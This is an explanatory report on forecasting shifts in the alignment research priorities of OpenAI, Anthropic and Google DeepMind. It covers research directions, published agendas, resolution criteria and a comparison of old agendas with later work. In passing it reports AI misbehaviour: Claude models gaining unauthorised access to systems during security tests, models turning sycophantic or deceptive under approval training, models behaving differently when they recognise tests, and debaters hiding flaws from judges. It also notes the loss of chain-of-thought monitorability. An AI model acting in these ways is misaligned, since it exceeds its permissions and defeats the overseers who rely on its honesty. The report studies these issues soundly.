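# Forecasting changes in the alignment research priorities of frontier AI labs

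## Alignment research at AI labs and the plans they publish

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. This report deals mainly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs publish research agendas, which set out the problems and directions a team intends to work on, usually without dates. Sometimes they also publish roadmaps, which list goals with target dates. Their priorities often change afterwards. Forecasting such a change means estimating the probability that a lab will start, stop or sharply resize a given line of work by a given date.

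Changing a plan is not always a failure, since a team may drop a technique after learning that it does not work. A team may also drop one because the company wanted to use its computers for other work, which shows how committed the company was to the plan. Both reasons can apply to the same decision, and outsiders often cannot tell them apart.

The word "alignment" is loosely defined, which will make it harder to judge whether a lab is still working on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A lab can therefore move a good deal of work in or out of "alignment" just by relabelling it.

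### The main research directions

A research direction is a line of work that covers more than one technique, and a method is one of those techniques. A lab can give up a method and keep the direction. Five directions recur in the labs' plans.

**Training from human feedback.** Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people who score answers one at a time give inconsistent marks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a lab instead shows people two answers and asks which is better. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so equal scores give 50 per cent and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. The lab then trains the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting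 too far from the model it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early version from 2017, in which Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons between short stretches of behaviour to train reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots. Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained too hard for human approval can become deceptive or sycophantic (prone to flatter users at the expense of accuracy).

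**Scalable oversight** is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. Google DeepMind calls its version "amplified oversight". RLHF assumes that the people comparing two answers can tell which is better. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* illustrates how this can fail with the example of a chess novice, who has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. One approach to scalable oversight splits a hard-to-judge task into parts that are easier to judge. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge.

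In debate, a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones, so that the opponent cannot find the piece with the flaw in it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a partial fix by their colleagues at Google DeepMind. The opponent assigns a probability to every claim, and the dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, which it cannot do because its own argument is too confusing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

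**Mechanistic interpretability** is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Researchers can see every simulated neuron in a model, but early on they found no neuron that fired only for cats. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay survey from September 2026, explains the later idea that combinations of neurons represent concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", and 1 and 3 together for "chair", so a modest number of neurons can represent many concepts.

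A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to undo this mixing. It represents the model's activity as a sum of parts drawn from a very large set, and is trained to reconstruct that activity accurately with as few parts as possible. Researchers then label each part by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels can make the method seem more precise than it is. For example, a part labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. A linear probe is cruder. The researcher averages a model's activity over many texts about one topic and then looks for the same pattern elsewhere.

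Researchers disagree about whether most neurons in large modern models have one main function. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they do. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the reactions in *I Can See Everything* and concluded that the result was important but had attracted a good deal of hype.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text, usually with another model, to catch unwanted behaviour. The text may not match the computation that produced the answer, but Shah and Farquhar argue that this tends to happen on easy tasks, which the model could do without the text. They argue that when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the relevant information has to appear in the text.

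That reply holds only while models need to write out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the real computation, the monitor must catch the harm, and the text must reveal something that the model's actions alone would not. All three labs reported problems with monitorability in 2026. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in its GPT-6 Astra model, Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful ones. This research direction is unusually vulnerable because a decision about how to build the next model, made by people outside the alignment team, could remove the written reasoning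 that the team studies.

Labs test for dangerous behaviour with evaluations, which systematically measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, and with red teams, which are people or automated systems that search for failures as an adversary would. In a late 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes three sources of evidence. Fixed test sets track known failures from one model to the next. Monitoring during training and real use shows how models behave on genuine tasks. Auditor agents, AI systems given a large amount of computing power, keep altering a situation until the model under test misbehaves.

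A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped to rank models. But newer models may recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones, so researchers in this area keep having to replace their methods even when nobody's priorities have changed.

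### The three labs

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, makes Gemini. The three labs organize alignment research differently, so the number of people listed on a team's page isn't comparable across them. Anthropic lists alignment, interpretability and a "Frontier Red Team" as separate groups, and divides the alignment group's work into training and evaluation and oversight. At Google DeepMind, a single AGI Safety and Alignment Team covers interpretability, oversight and alignment evaluations, while work on severe risks from frontier models has spread to many teams across Google. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) OpenAI has dedicated alignment and safety teams, but *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research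 blog, describes the research as the shared work of many teams.

### What the labs publish

*Agenda essays* give the broadest view. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the company's principles, including a preference for safety methods that improve as models improve, and calls them a "current snapshot". Google DeepMind (2025) issued a readable summary of its approach alongside a long technical paper. Such essays are written in the company's name for a broad audience, including the public, officials, critics and possible recruits, and they contain few commitments that anyone could check. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is more specialised. In it, the lab's alignment scientists suggest problems to outside researchers who ask what they could usefully work on, but these recommendations don't commit the lab to working on the problems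 itself.

In *team launches*, labs name the people who will do the work. When Anthropic introduced its Safeguards Research Team, it named the leader, nine members and the topics, such as resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but set no deadline. The most important readers are potential hires and collaborators. A launch is good evidence that the work has staff on the day of the announcement. Some labs also commit resources and set a deadline. When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged a share of its computing power and set a four-year target.

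*Dated goal lists* are rarer. The main example is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic addresses it first to its own departments, hoping that public targets will force them to coordinate, and then to other developers, policymakers and customers. The company states that the goals may change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accordingly describes them as non-binding. Because the goals are dated, outsiders know when to ask whether they were met.

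*Updates on priorities* come from the people who run the teams, who write mostly for their peers. In their summary, Shah and Farquhar go through each area of their team's work, identify which have grown, and explain where they changed their minds. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a smaller update, a note on the interpretability team's priorities signed by five of its members. These texts are often the best evidence of a change because they were written by the people who made it, but they appear irregularly and describe decisions already made. Shah and Farquhar's summary came nearly two years after their team's previous one.

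*Papers and research notes* are reports by individual researchers on work they have done, and do not commit the lab to further work. They vary in how polished they are. OpenAI likens its alignment blog to a lab notebook, for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Papers appeal to forecasters because they are hard to fake and easy to count, but a lack of papers on a topic is only weak evidence that a lab isn't working on it. Shah and Farquhar, for example, write that most of their oversight team's effort goes into debate experiments it has not yet published.

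### Who needs the forecasts

Job seekers read labs' published plans as descriptions of the work they would do. Someone who spends a year learning a method to join a team may arrive after the team has moved on. But a candidate who expects every agenda to be dropped will turn down a job on work that would have lasted.

Outside researchers have a similar problem over a longer period. Many want to do work the labs will not do, or to build on work the labs have started, and both strategies depend on predicting what the labs will do next. The labs also try to influence what outside researchers work on. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, for example, describes how the lab's interpretability team changed its approach and calls on researchers in industry and academia to do the same. An academic who trains students in the new approach is betting that the team will still favor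 it when the students graduate. If the team does not, the academic and students may lose the lab's tools and advice, as well as their most receptive audience.

Funders choose between duplicating the labs' work and filling the gaps around it. If a lab abandons a line of research that a funder expected it to continue, the field may lose a year or two before anyone else can hire for it. A funder that wrongly expects a lab to stop spends its grants on a weaker version of work a richer organisation is already doing.

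Public bodies have the most at stake when a lab changes its research priorities. Google DeepMind (2025) announced joint research on monitoring models' chains of thought with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so a change in the lab's plans would affect the institute's own programme. Regulators who write rules around a safeguard need it to exist when the rules take effect. They have some reason for caution, since Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Regulators may leave a danger uncovered if they trust a plan too much, or lose some goodwill and waste effort imposing a duty the lab was about to meet by itself if they trust it too little.

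### Base rates, reference classes and hazard rates

Forecasters in any field start by asking how often similar things have happened before. Suppose a café opens on the corner and a neighbour wants to know whether it will close within three years. She finds that 40 cafés opened in the town over the past decade and that 16 of them closed within three years. The *base rate*, the frequency of the event in comparable past cases, is 16 in 40, or 40 per cent. The 40 cafés are her *reference class*, the set of cases from which she takes the rate. A different reference class, such as every business that has rented that corner, could have given her a different answer.

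Now suppose that 8 of the 40 cafés closed in their first year, 4 in the second and 4 in the third. The *hazard rate* is the chance, per unit of time, that something still unchanged will change. In the first year it was 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent. In the second it was 4 out of the remaining 32, or 12.5 per cent, and in the third 4 out of 28, or about 14 per cent. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival, 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.857, gives a 0.60 chance of lasting all three years, which agrees with the base rate. The yearly figures become useful once time has passed. If the café is still open after a year, the neighbour should lower her estimate of the chance that it will close by the end of its third year from 40 per cent to 25, because 8 of the 32 cafés that got that far closed in the next two years.

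The café example also applies to research agendas. The reference class might be the same team's earlier agendas, the agendas of all three labs, or industry research projects in general. Closer classes have fewer members, and with only three labs the closest ones are very small. The risk of an agenda ending may not fall with age as the café's does. A research plan may be least likely to be dropped just after it is announced, while the team still believes in it and the budget is new.

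## Stating the question so that it can be settled

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster first has to decide what counts as an event. Two people could watch the same year and disagree about whether Anthropic changed its alignment priorities. One might say yes because a goal was postponed, while the other says no because a team page still lists the same research directions. They need to agree beforehand on a deadline, the kind of change they mean, a threshold for "changed" and a source for settling the question.

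### Five levels of change

A lab can change the problem it works on, meaning the danger or failure it wants to prevent. It can change a research direction, a method within that direction, or a goal with a date. It can also change a team's staff or computing power, or close the team. The table gives a workable threshold for each level. The quarter in the last row is a convention, and a third would work as well, but the forecaster has to choose the figure before seeing the outcome.

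| Level | Counts as changed when | Source that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The lab takes up a problem that its earlier statement did not cover, or drops one that it did | The next version of the same company-wide statement |
| Research direction | The team adds a direction to its stated main priorities, or removes one | The team's own page, or an update on its priorities |
| Method | Team members write that they have started, stopped or sharply resized work with a named method | A post or paper by those members |
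| Dated goal | The lab moves the date, retires the goal unfinished, or rewords it so that some result would meet one version and not the other | The roadmap and its log of changes |
| Team and resources | The lab creates, merges or dissolves a team, or changes its staff or computing power by a quarter or more within a year | A company statement, or two news reports with separate sources |

Real cases often fall close to these lines. In August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this partly to two alignment failings, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier reports on its models, so its increased attention to them does not count as a change of problem, although it may show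 up as a change of staffing.

Disputes over how a research direction has changed usually come from its name. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its new approach, it wrote that the approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it did not much care what the team was called. Forecasters will disagree about whether the old direction ended or widened, depending on whether they go by the label or by the people and their tools. They can avoid this dispute by listing the team's main priorities before the forecast period starts and checking that list at the end.

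Labs rarely abandon a method on a particular day. In June 2026, while Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its older agenda, Anthropic still published a note on a new variant of the sparse autoencoder. The note came from the company's fellows program, so it doesn't show whether the team's permanent members still relied on the method. Without a statement from the team, the right entry is "no change".

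Goals with dates have the clearest sources, but labs can reword them. Anthropic had committed to updating its public constitution for Claude, the document on how the model should behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old roadmap entries, the company changed the goal in July 2026 so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called the edit a clarification, but the goal counts as changed because some conduct would meet the new version and fail the old one. For example, the company could now revise the constitution internally and publish nothing for as long as it deployed no model trained on the revision.

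Staff numbers are the hardest to check. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. The projects covered alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how many of these people joined the alignment team or whether they enlarged it by a quarter, so the team's entry has to be "unclear".

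### Why the levels need separate forecasts

Suppose a team pursues one research direction with three methods, and has a 40 per cent chance of dropping each method within a year, independently of the others. The chance that it drops at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. The chance that it leaves the direction altogether might be only 5 per cent. Someone who cares about the direction will be badly misled if they hear only that there is a 78 per cent chance of "change".

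Team closures are an unreliable sign that a company's research direction has changed. A company can dissolve a team while its members continue the same work in other groups. It can also keep a team's name and web page but give its people different work, and someone who watches only for closures will miss that change.

Pooling also counts one decision several times. If a company closes a team, cancels its dated goal and abandons its method at a single meeting, a pooled list gains three entries. A forecaster who treats them as three independent events will think the sample is larger than it is and be too confident. The levels do affect one another, so the closure of a team should raise the estimated probability that its direction will end. Making that adjustment requires a separate forecast for each level.

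### Decision and announcement

The *announcement lag* is the time between a team changing its work and saying so in public. It varies a good deal. In a post dated 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a pivot it had made "over the past year". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, used the same phrase about Anthropic's team. Neither post gives a date for the decision, and a gradual shift may have no single date. Anthropic's August post on alignment and security, by contrast, covered changes from the previous month.

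Roadmaps have shorter lags, probably because somebody has to keep the log up to date. Anthropic completed a goal on automated red-teaming on 6 October 2026 and recorded it 13 days later, on 19 October. It finished an internal report on data retention on 29 March and, according to the roadmap's log, recorded it four days later, on 2 April.

All these lags come from changes that a lab announced. One commenter wrote under Google DeepMind's post that "Most people pivot quietly". If that is right, the known cases make labs look more forthcoming than they are, because the sample leaves out unannounced changes.

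The lag between a decision and its announcement matters most just after an announcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 3 per cent chance each month of deciding on a new priority, that it announces every such decision nine months later, and that it has just announced the last of its earlier decisions. Over the next 13 months, the chance of a decision is 1 − 0.97¹³, or about 33 per cent. But only decisions from the first four months will become public in that time, so the chance of an announcement is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent. An accurate forecast of the decision would therefore be almost three times too high if it were scored against announcements.

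A forecaster has to specify whether the question is about a lab's decision to change its priorities or its announcement of the change. Job seekers care about the decision, but outsiders can usually verify only the announcement, and a forecast can't be scored if nobody can verify the outcome.

### A worked case: OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. It reorganised the guidance around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting people's agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI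 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* called the Spec a "public roadmap". Assessing the levels one at a time shows a much smaller change in OpenAI's alignment priorities than the major one a forecaster might well record from the headline.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec does not count as a change of problem, because the threshold concerns what a statement covers, not its headings. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sorted the risks from OpenAI's models into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, compares that version with the new one, whose categories are manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Manipulation is new as a heading, but the old "misaligned goals" category already included a model misled by a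 third party, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website. The heading "misaligned goals" is gone, but "failures originating with GPT" is broad enough to include both misaligned goals and execution errors.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec does not show a change in **research direction**, though careful readers are most likely to disagree about this case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision reflects an aim of OpenAI's work on "value alignment", which is to have models apply human values in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human intent. Some readers will conclude that OpenAI has made this direction a top priority. Others will point to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which reports OpenAI's position that the five principles were already in the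 document and that the new arrangement explains the reasons for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a framework for model behaviour. The revision does not meet the threshold because the Spec does not list what the company's researchers work on, and only such a list could settle the point.

It is unclear whether OpenAI changed its research methods. The strongest evidence in the announcement is OpenAI's statement that it had been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values. But it named no method and did not say that it had given up an older one. The work had also begun before 29 October, on a date OpenAI did not give, so anyone who records a change here is recording the announcement rather than the decision. The entry should stay open until OpenAI publishes results.

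There is no dated goal to record, because OpenAI promised to share results in future updates but, as Infobae points out, gave no date. The Spec is not a roadmap in the sense used here, despite CNA's phrase.

**Team and resources: no change shown.** Neither Newsroom America nor Infobae reports any movement of staff or computing power.

There is also disagreement about how much the Spec itself changed. OpenAI described most of what it removed as detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz noticed that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer had their own sections, and he objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also regretted that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the user level, where they can. But he welcomed a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Overall, he judged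 the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, with its absolute prohibitions unchanged.

A forecaster could accept all of these observations and still record either "OpenAI gave up two aims for its models' character" or "OpenAI tidied a document", which it had last revised only ten weeks earlier. Both entries would describe the behaviour OpenAI wants from its models, which can change while researchers keep doing the same work. OpenAI itself had called the Spec "just one component of our overall safety strategy". For a forecast about research priorities, the reorganisation therefore counts as no change at four levels and as an open entry at the fifth.

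### Two questions to forecast

**(a) Will Anthropic's interpretability team publicly announce another change of its main priorities by 31 December 2027?** In the post of 3 December 2026, Lindsey gave the team's main priorities as monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic science of how models think and generalise. The answer is yes if, between 4 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, Anthropic or the team announces that the team has dropped or demoted one of these three, or added another of equal rank. The announcement must appear on Anthropic's website or on the team's own site, Transformer Circuits Thread. New papers, new methods, press reports of staff moves and further explanations of the 2026 shift do not count.

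If Anthropic renames or merges the team, the question applies to the group that most of its members join. If Anthropic dissolves the team, the answer is yes only if it also states that it is giving up or demoting one of the three priorities. When the wording of a statement is unclear, two people judge it separately, and a third decides if they disagree. If the third cannot decide, the answer is no.

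**Question (b): Will a roadmap goal open on 19 October 2026 reach its target date unchanged?** This applies separately to every dated goal on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap after that day's edits. A forecast of 70 per cent would mean expecting about seven in ten goals to reach their dates unchanged. Anthropic added two policy goals that day: a proposal on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Three older goals from the May version of the roadmap were presumably still open, because they do not appear in the archive of completed and altered goals. Automated investigations of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI development are due on 1 January 2027, and a broad improvement in security is due on 1 July 2027.

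None of the five is strictly an alignment research goal. The only goal that the May roadmap listed under alignment, on upholding Claude's constitution, was among those Anthropic retired on 19 October. Question (b) therefore measures how well Anthropic's dated goals last in general and provides only indirect evidence about alignment research.

The answer for each goal is yes if, by 30 days after the target date, Anthropic has not postponed it, retired it unfinished or reworded it in substance, using the threshold in the table. The 30 days are included because Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its deadline. A rule that stopped at the deadline would have missed that retirement and recorded the goal as changed only because of the rewording in July. A goal that Anthropic completes early counts as a yes, as does one that it misses without altering, because the question is whether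 the plan lasts, not whether the company delivers. The answers come from the roadmap's log and the archive of previous goals. The same three judges decide cases of unclear rewording, and a goal on which they cannot agree counts as unchanged. Doubtful cases therefore count as "no change" in both questions, which will make change look slightly rarer than it is. If the log disappears and no saved copy exists, the forecaster leaves the affected goals out of the count.

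## Comparing published agendas with the work that followed

Most of the labs' alignment plans set no deadlines, but a forecaster can still list what an old agenda proposed and look for each item in the lab's later work. Five documents are old enough for a two-year check: two DeepMind papers from 2017 and 2018, before the lab became Google DeepMind; OpenAI's agenda of August 2022; Anthropic's of March 2023; and a summary by Google DeepMind's safety team from August 2024. The 2025 agendas are too recent for that check, and this section uses them mainly as evidence of what became of the older ones.

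### What the agendas proposed

DeepMind's early safety work dealt with agents that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for these agents. The agent sees a reward, while a score hidden from it measures whether it behaves as its designers intended. In a *specification* problem, the reward and the hidden score measure different things, so the designers have rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a *robustness* problem, they measure the same thing but the agent still goes wrong, perhaps because its surroundings have changed since training.

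A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general answer to specification problems. As in RLHF, the agent trains against a reward model learned from people's feedback. When a task is too complex for the user to judge, agents already trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent, a method called recursive reward modelling. The proposal assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues also listed five ways to gain trust in the trained agent: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and theoretical guarantees.

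Jan Leike was also the first author of OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which made recursive reward modelling the lab's main direction. The agenda had three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training it to help people evaluate other AI, and training it to do alignment research. In one early result, a model's critiques of its own summaries helped people find 50 per cent more flaws. OpenAI admitted that it was investing too little in robustness and interpretability, and invited people who worked on them to apply.

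In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic named six research directions. One, process-oriented learning, meant rewarding a model for steps that people can follow and approve instead of for the final outcome. Another, testing for dangerous failure modes, meant deliberately training traits such as deception into small models to study them. Anthropic also mentioned methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with AI feedback, and influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed to an output.

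*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described three "big bets": amplified oversight, mechanistic interpretability, and "frontier safety", which meant checking whether models could cause catastrophes and preparing for models that can. The team had also long studied causal alignment, which uses cause-and-effect models to work out an agent's incentives. The team listed adversarial training (training on inputs designed to make the model fail), uncertainty estimation and monitoring as future work.

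### Forty items checked

For OpenAI, the later evidence is its 2025 statement on safety and its late 2026 post on measuring alignment. For Anthropic, it is the current team page and the dated list of articles on the *Alignment Science Blog*, which runs from April 2022 to July 2026. For Google DeepMind, it is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and the team's July 2026 summary. The 23-month gap between that summary and the 2024 one is counted here as two years.

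"Not visible" means only that these later documents do not mention the item. A change of method, as defined earlier, is a stricter test because it requires a statement from the team. Sparse autoencoders are the only "not visible" item that meets it. Items in the same row are counted separately.

| Agenda | Item | Level | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2022 | AI that departs from human intent | Problem | Continues | "Misaligned AI" is one of three categories of failure in OpenAI's 2025 statement |
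| OpenAI 2022 | Training with human feedback | Direction | Continues | OpenAI still discusses it as part of training in 2025 |
| OpenAI 2022 | AI help for human evaluators | Direction | Renamed | "Scalable oversight" in 2025 |
| OpenAI 2022 | AI that does alignment research | Direction | Continues in part | Auditor agents in OpenAI's 2026 post |
| OpenAI 2022 | Recursive reward modelling | Method | Merged | Name gone; OpenAI cites AI-written critiques, one of its 2022 examples |
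| OpenAI 2022 | Debate; iterated amplification | Method | Not visible | In neither later document |
| Anthropic 2023 | AI with conflicting goals; social disruption | Problem | Continue | Alignment, Societal Impacts and Economics groups on Anthropic's team page |
| Anthropic 2023 | Mechanistic interpretability | Direction | Continues | Separate group with 35 posts |
| Anthropic 2023 | Scalable oversight | Direction | Continues | April 2026 article on supervising strong models with weak ones |
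| Anthropic 2023 | Process-oriented learning | Direction | Not visible | No article title names it |
| Anthropic 2023 | Understanding generalisation | Direction | Continues | Two articles in May 2026 |
| Anthropic 2023 | Testing for dangerous failure modes | Direction | Continues | March 2026 release of 56 models with implanted behaviours |
| Anthropic 2023 | Societal impacts | Direction | Continues | Separate group with 25 posts |
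| Anthropic 2023 | Constitutional AI | Method | Merged | May 2026 work on teaching models their written specifications |
| Anthropic 2023 | Human-assisted supervision | Method | Not visible | On the team page in March 2026, since removed |
| Anthropic 2023 | Debate; influence functions | Method | Not visible | No titles on debate; last on influence functions in August 2023 |
| Anthropic 2023 | Red-teaming by several AI agents trained together | Method | Merged | Automated auditing tools such as Petri |
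| Anthropic 2023 | Model-generated evaluations | Method | Continues | Bloom, a tool released in December 2025 |
| DeepMind 2017 | Specification | Problem | Renamed | "Misalignment" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| DeepMind 2017 | Robustness | Problem | Continues | "Robust training" in the same paper |
| DeepMind 2018 | Reward modelling | Direction | Merged | Amplified oversight now covers how to reward strong systems |
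| DeepMind 2018 | Testing; interpretability | Direction | Continue | Shah and Farquhar report work on both |
| DeepMind 2018 | Design choices | Direction | Renamed | "Safer design patterns" in 2025 |
| DeepMind 2018 | Theoretical guarantees | Direction | Continues | Theory of debate and a proof about capable agents |
| DeepMind 2018 | Formal verification | Direction | Not visible | In neither the 2024 nor the 2026 summary |
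| DeepMind 2018 | Recursive reward modelling | Method | Merged | Research on AI help for human raters |
| Google DeepMind 2024 | Amplified oversight; frontier safety; causal alignment; monitoring | Direction | Continue | Each is an area of work in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind 2024 | Mechanistic interpretability | Direction | Renamed | "Language model interpretability" |
| Google DeepMind 2024 | Debate; dangerous-capability evaluations | Method | Continue | Shah and Farquhar report both |
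| Google DeepMind 2024 | Sparse autoencoders | Method | Sharply cut; counted as not visible | The team moved most of its effort elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind 2024 | Adversarial training; uncertainty estimation | Method | Not visible | Absent from the 2026 summary |

Four of the five problems continue, and one has a new name. Of the 20 directions, 14 continue, four have been renamed or merged into other work, and two are no longer visible. Only three of the 15 methods continue under their old names, while four continue as part of other work and eight are no longer visible. The agendas contained no dated goals or staffing pledges, so those two levels have no entries.

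Of OpenAI's seven items, three continue, two changed name or merged, and two are not visible. The same counts are eight, two and four for Anthropic's 14 items, and ten, five and four for Google DeepMind's 19. These figures do not measure which lab kept most closely to its agenda, because a lab that names more methods will lose more items, and Google DeepMind's team has published much fuller accounts of its recent work than OpenAI has.

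The forty cases are also not independent. Debate appears under all three labs, and interpretability appears three times. Recursive reward modelling appears under two labs largely because Leike worked at both, so a forecaster can treat what happened to it as evidence about only one idea.

### What vanished and what survived a bad result

Process-oriented learning is the most surprising omission from Anthropic's later publications. In 2023, Anthropic thought it might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. Anthropic may still use it in training without writing about it, but a job seeker who had prepared for it would have found no published research on it.

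A related idea appeared at Google DeepMind instead. Shah and Farquhar describe training an agent to optimise only one step at a time, while an overseer who can look further ahead decides which steps to approve. The agent then has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off several steps later, even one the overseer would have missed. Work on the idea continued at a different company after it was no longer visible in Anthropic's plans, so a forecast about the field would have had a different answer from one about Anthropic.

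Google DeepMind also had strong reasons to drop debate, but the method took up most of its oversight team's effort in 2026. Shah and colleagues had reported discouraging experiments in 2024. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate did much worse than giving the judge all the information, although theory suggested it should come close. When the debaters had no such advantage, weak AI judges did no better with a debate than without one. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, if at all.

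The researchers attributed the results to poor judging, since the debaters' arguments seemed good to them, and planned to train better judges and then the debaters. Researchers are more likely to keep working on a method with a known and fixable fault than its results alone would suggest.

A lab may also drop research that has succeeded scientifically. The same team had studied "grokking", in which a network that mastered its training examples long ago suddenly starts to do well on new ones. The team's theory correctly predicted several new phenomena. Shah and colleagues still stopped investing in this "science of deep learning", because it had mostly not produced the safety benefits they hoped for and other work looked more promising.

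Team pages can continue to describe a method long after the last published work on it. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science* preserves a copy of Anthropic's team page from 20 March 2026, which still described methods for people and language models to verify claims together. The last article on Anthropic's blog that was clearly about people using AI to oversee AI dates from November 2022. A forecaster who relied on the team page would have recorded three more years of activity than the articles support.

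### Priorities the early agendas missed

Anthropic's blog lists 19 articles from January to July 2026. Seven of them deal with four subjects that were not among the six directions of 2023:

- two on controlling or monitoring models that may be working against their developers;
- two on safeguards against misuse;
- two on the character, or "persona", that a model adopts;
- one on the behaviour of organisations made up of AI agents.

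That is 37 per cent of the articles, though articles vary greatly in size and the share of staff could be quite different.

All seven have a counterpart in the research directions that Anthropic recommended to outsiders in January 2025, although Anthropic warned that it was not listing its own work. Members of its alignment team wrote the entries, and people tend to recommend problems they want solved and sometimes later get the time to solve them. The recommendations were also easier to match than the 2023 agenda because they covered 16 topics, some very broad, and came only a year or so before the articles. At least one topic, detecting when a model's internal computation looks abnormal, has no article title of its own.

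Anthropic's work on Claude's persona began well before the team page had a heading for it. In March 2026 the page had sections on oversight and on stress-testing safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced the stress-testing section with one on "alignment training", which includes developing the ideal persona for Claude. The March page already linked to a June 2024 post on Claude's character, so the work predates the heading by at least 21 months.

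At Google DeepMind, three of the seven research areas in the July 2026 summary were not separate areas in 2024. "Agent control and monitorability" grew out of something the team had listed only as a future need. Alignment evaluations became a separate area. "Deep Alignment", which works on the alignment of current Gemini models, reversed an earlier policy of avoiding Gemini's day-to-day problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think that today's models are probably similar enough for solutions to carry over to the systems that will speed up AI research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) adds a group for automated alignment research to its list of the lab's safety teams, another line of work that the 2018 paper did not propose. Neither source gives the size of these groups.

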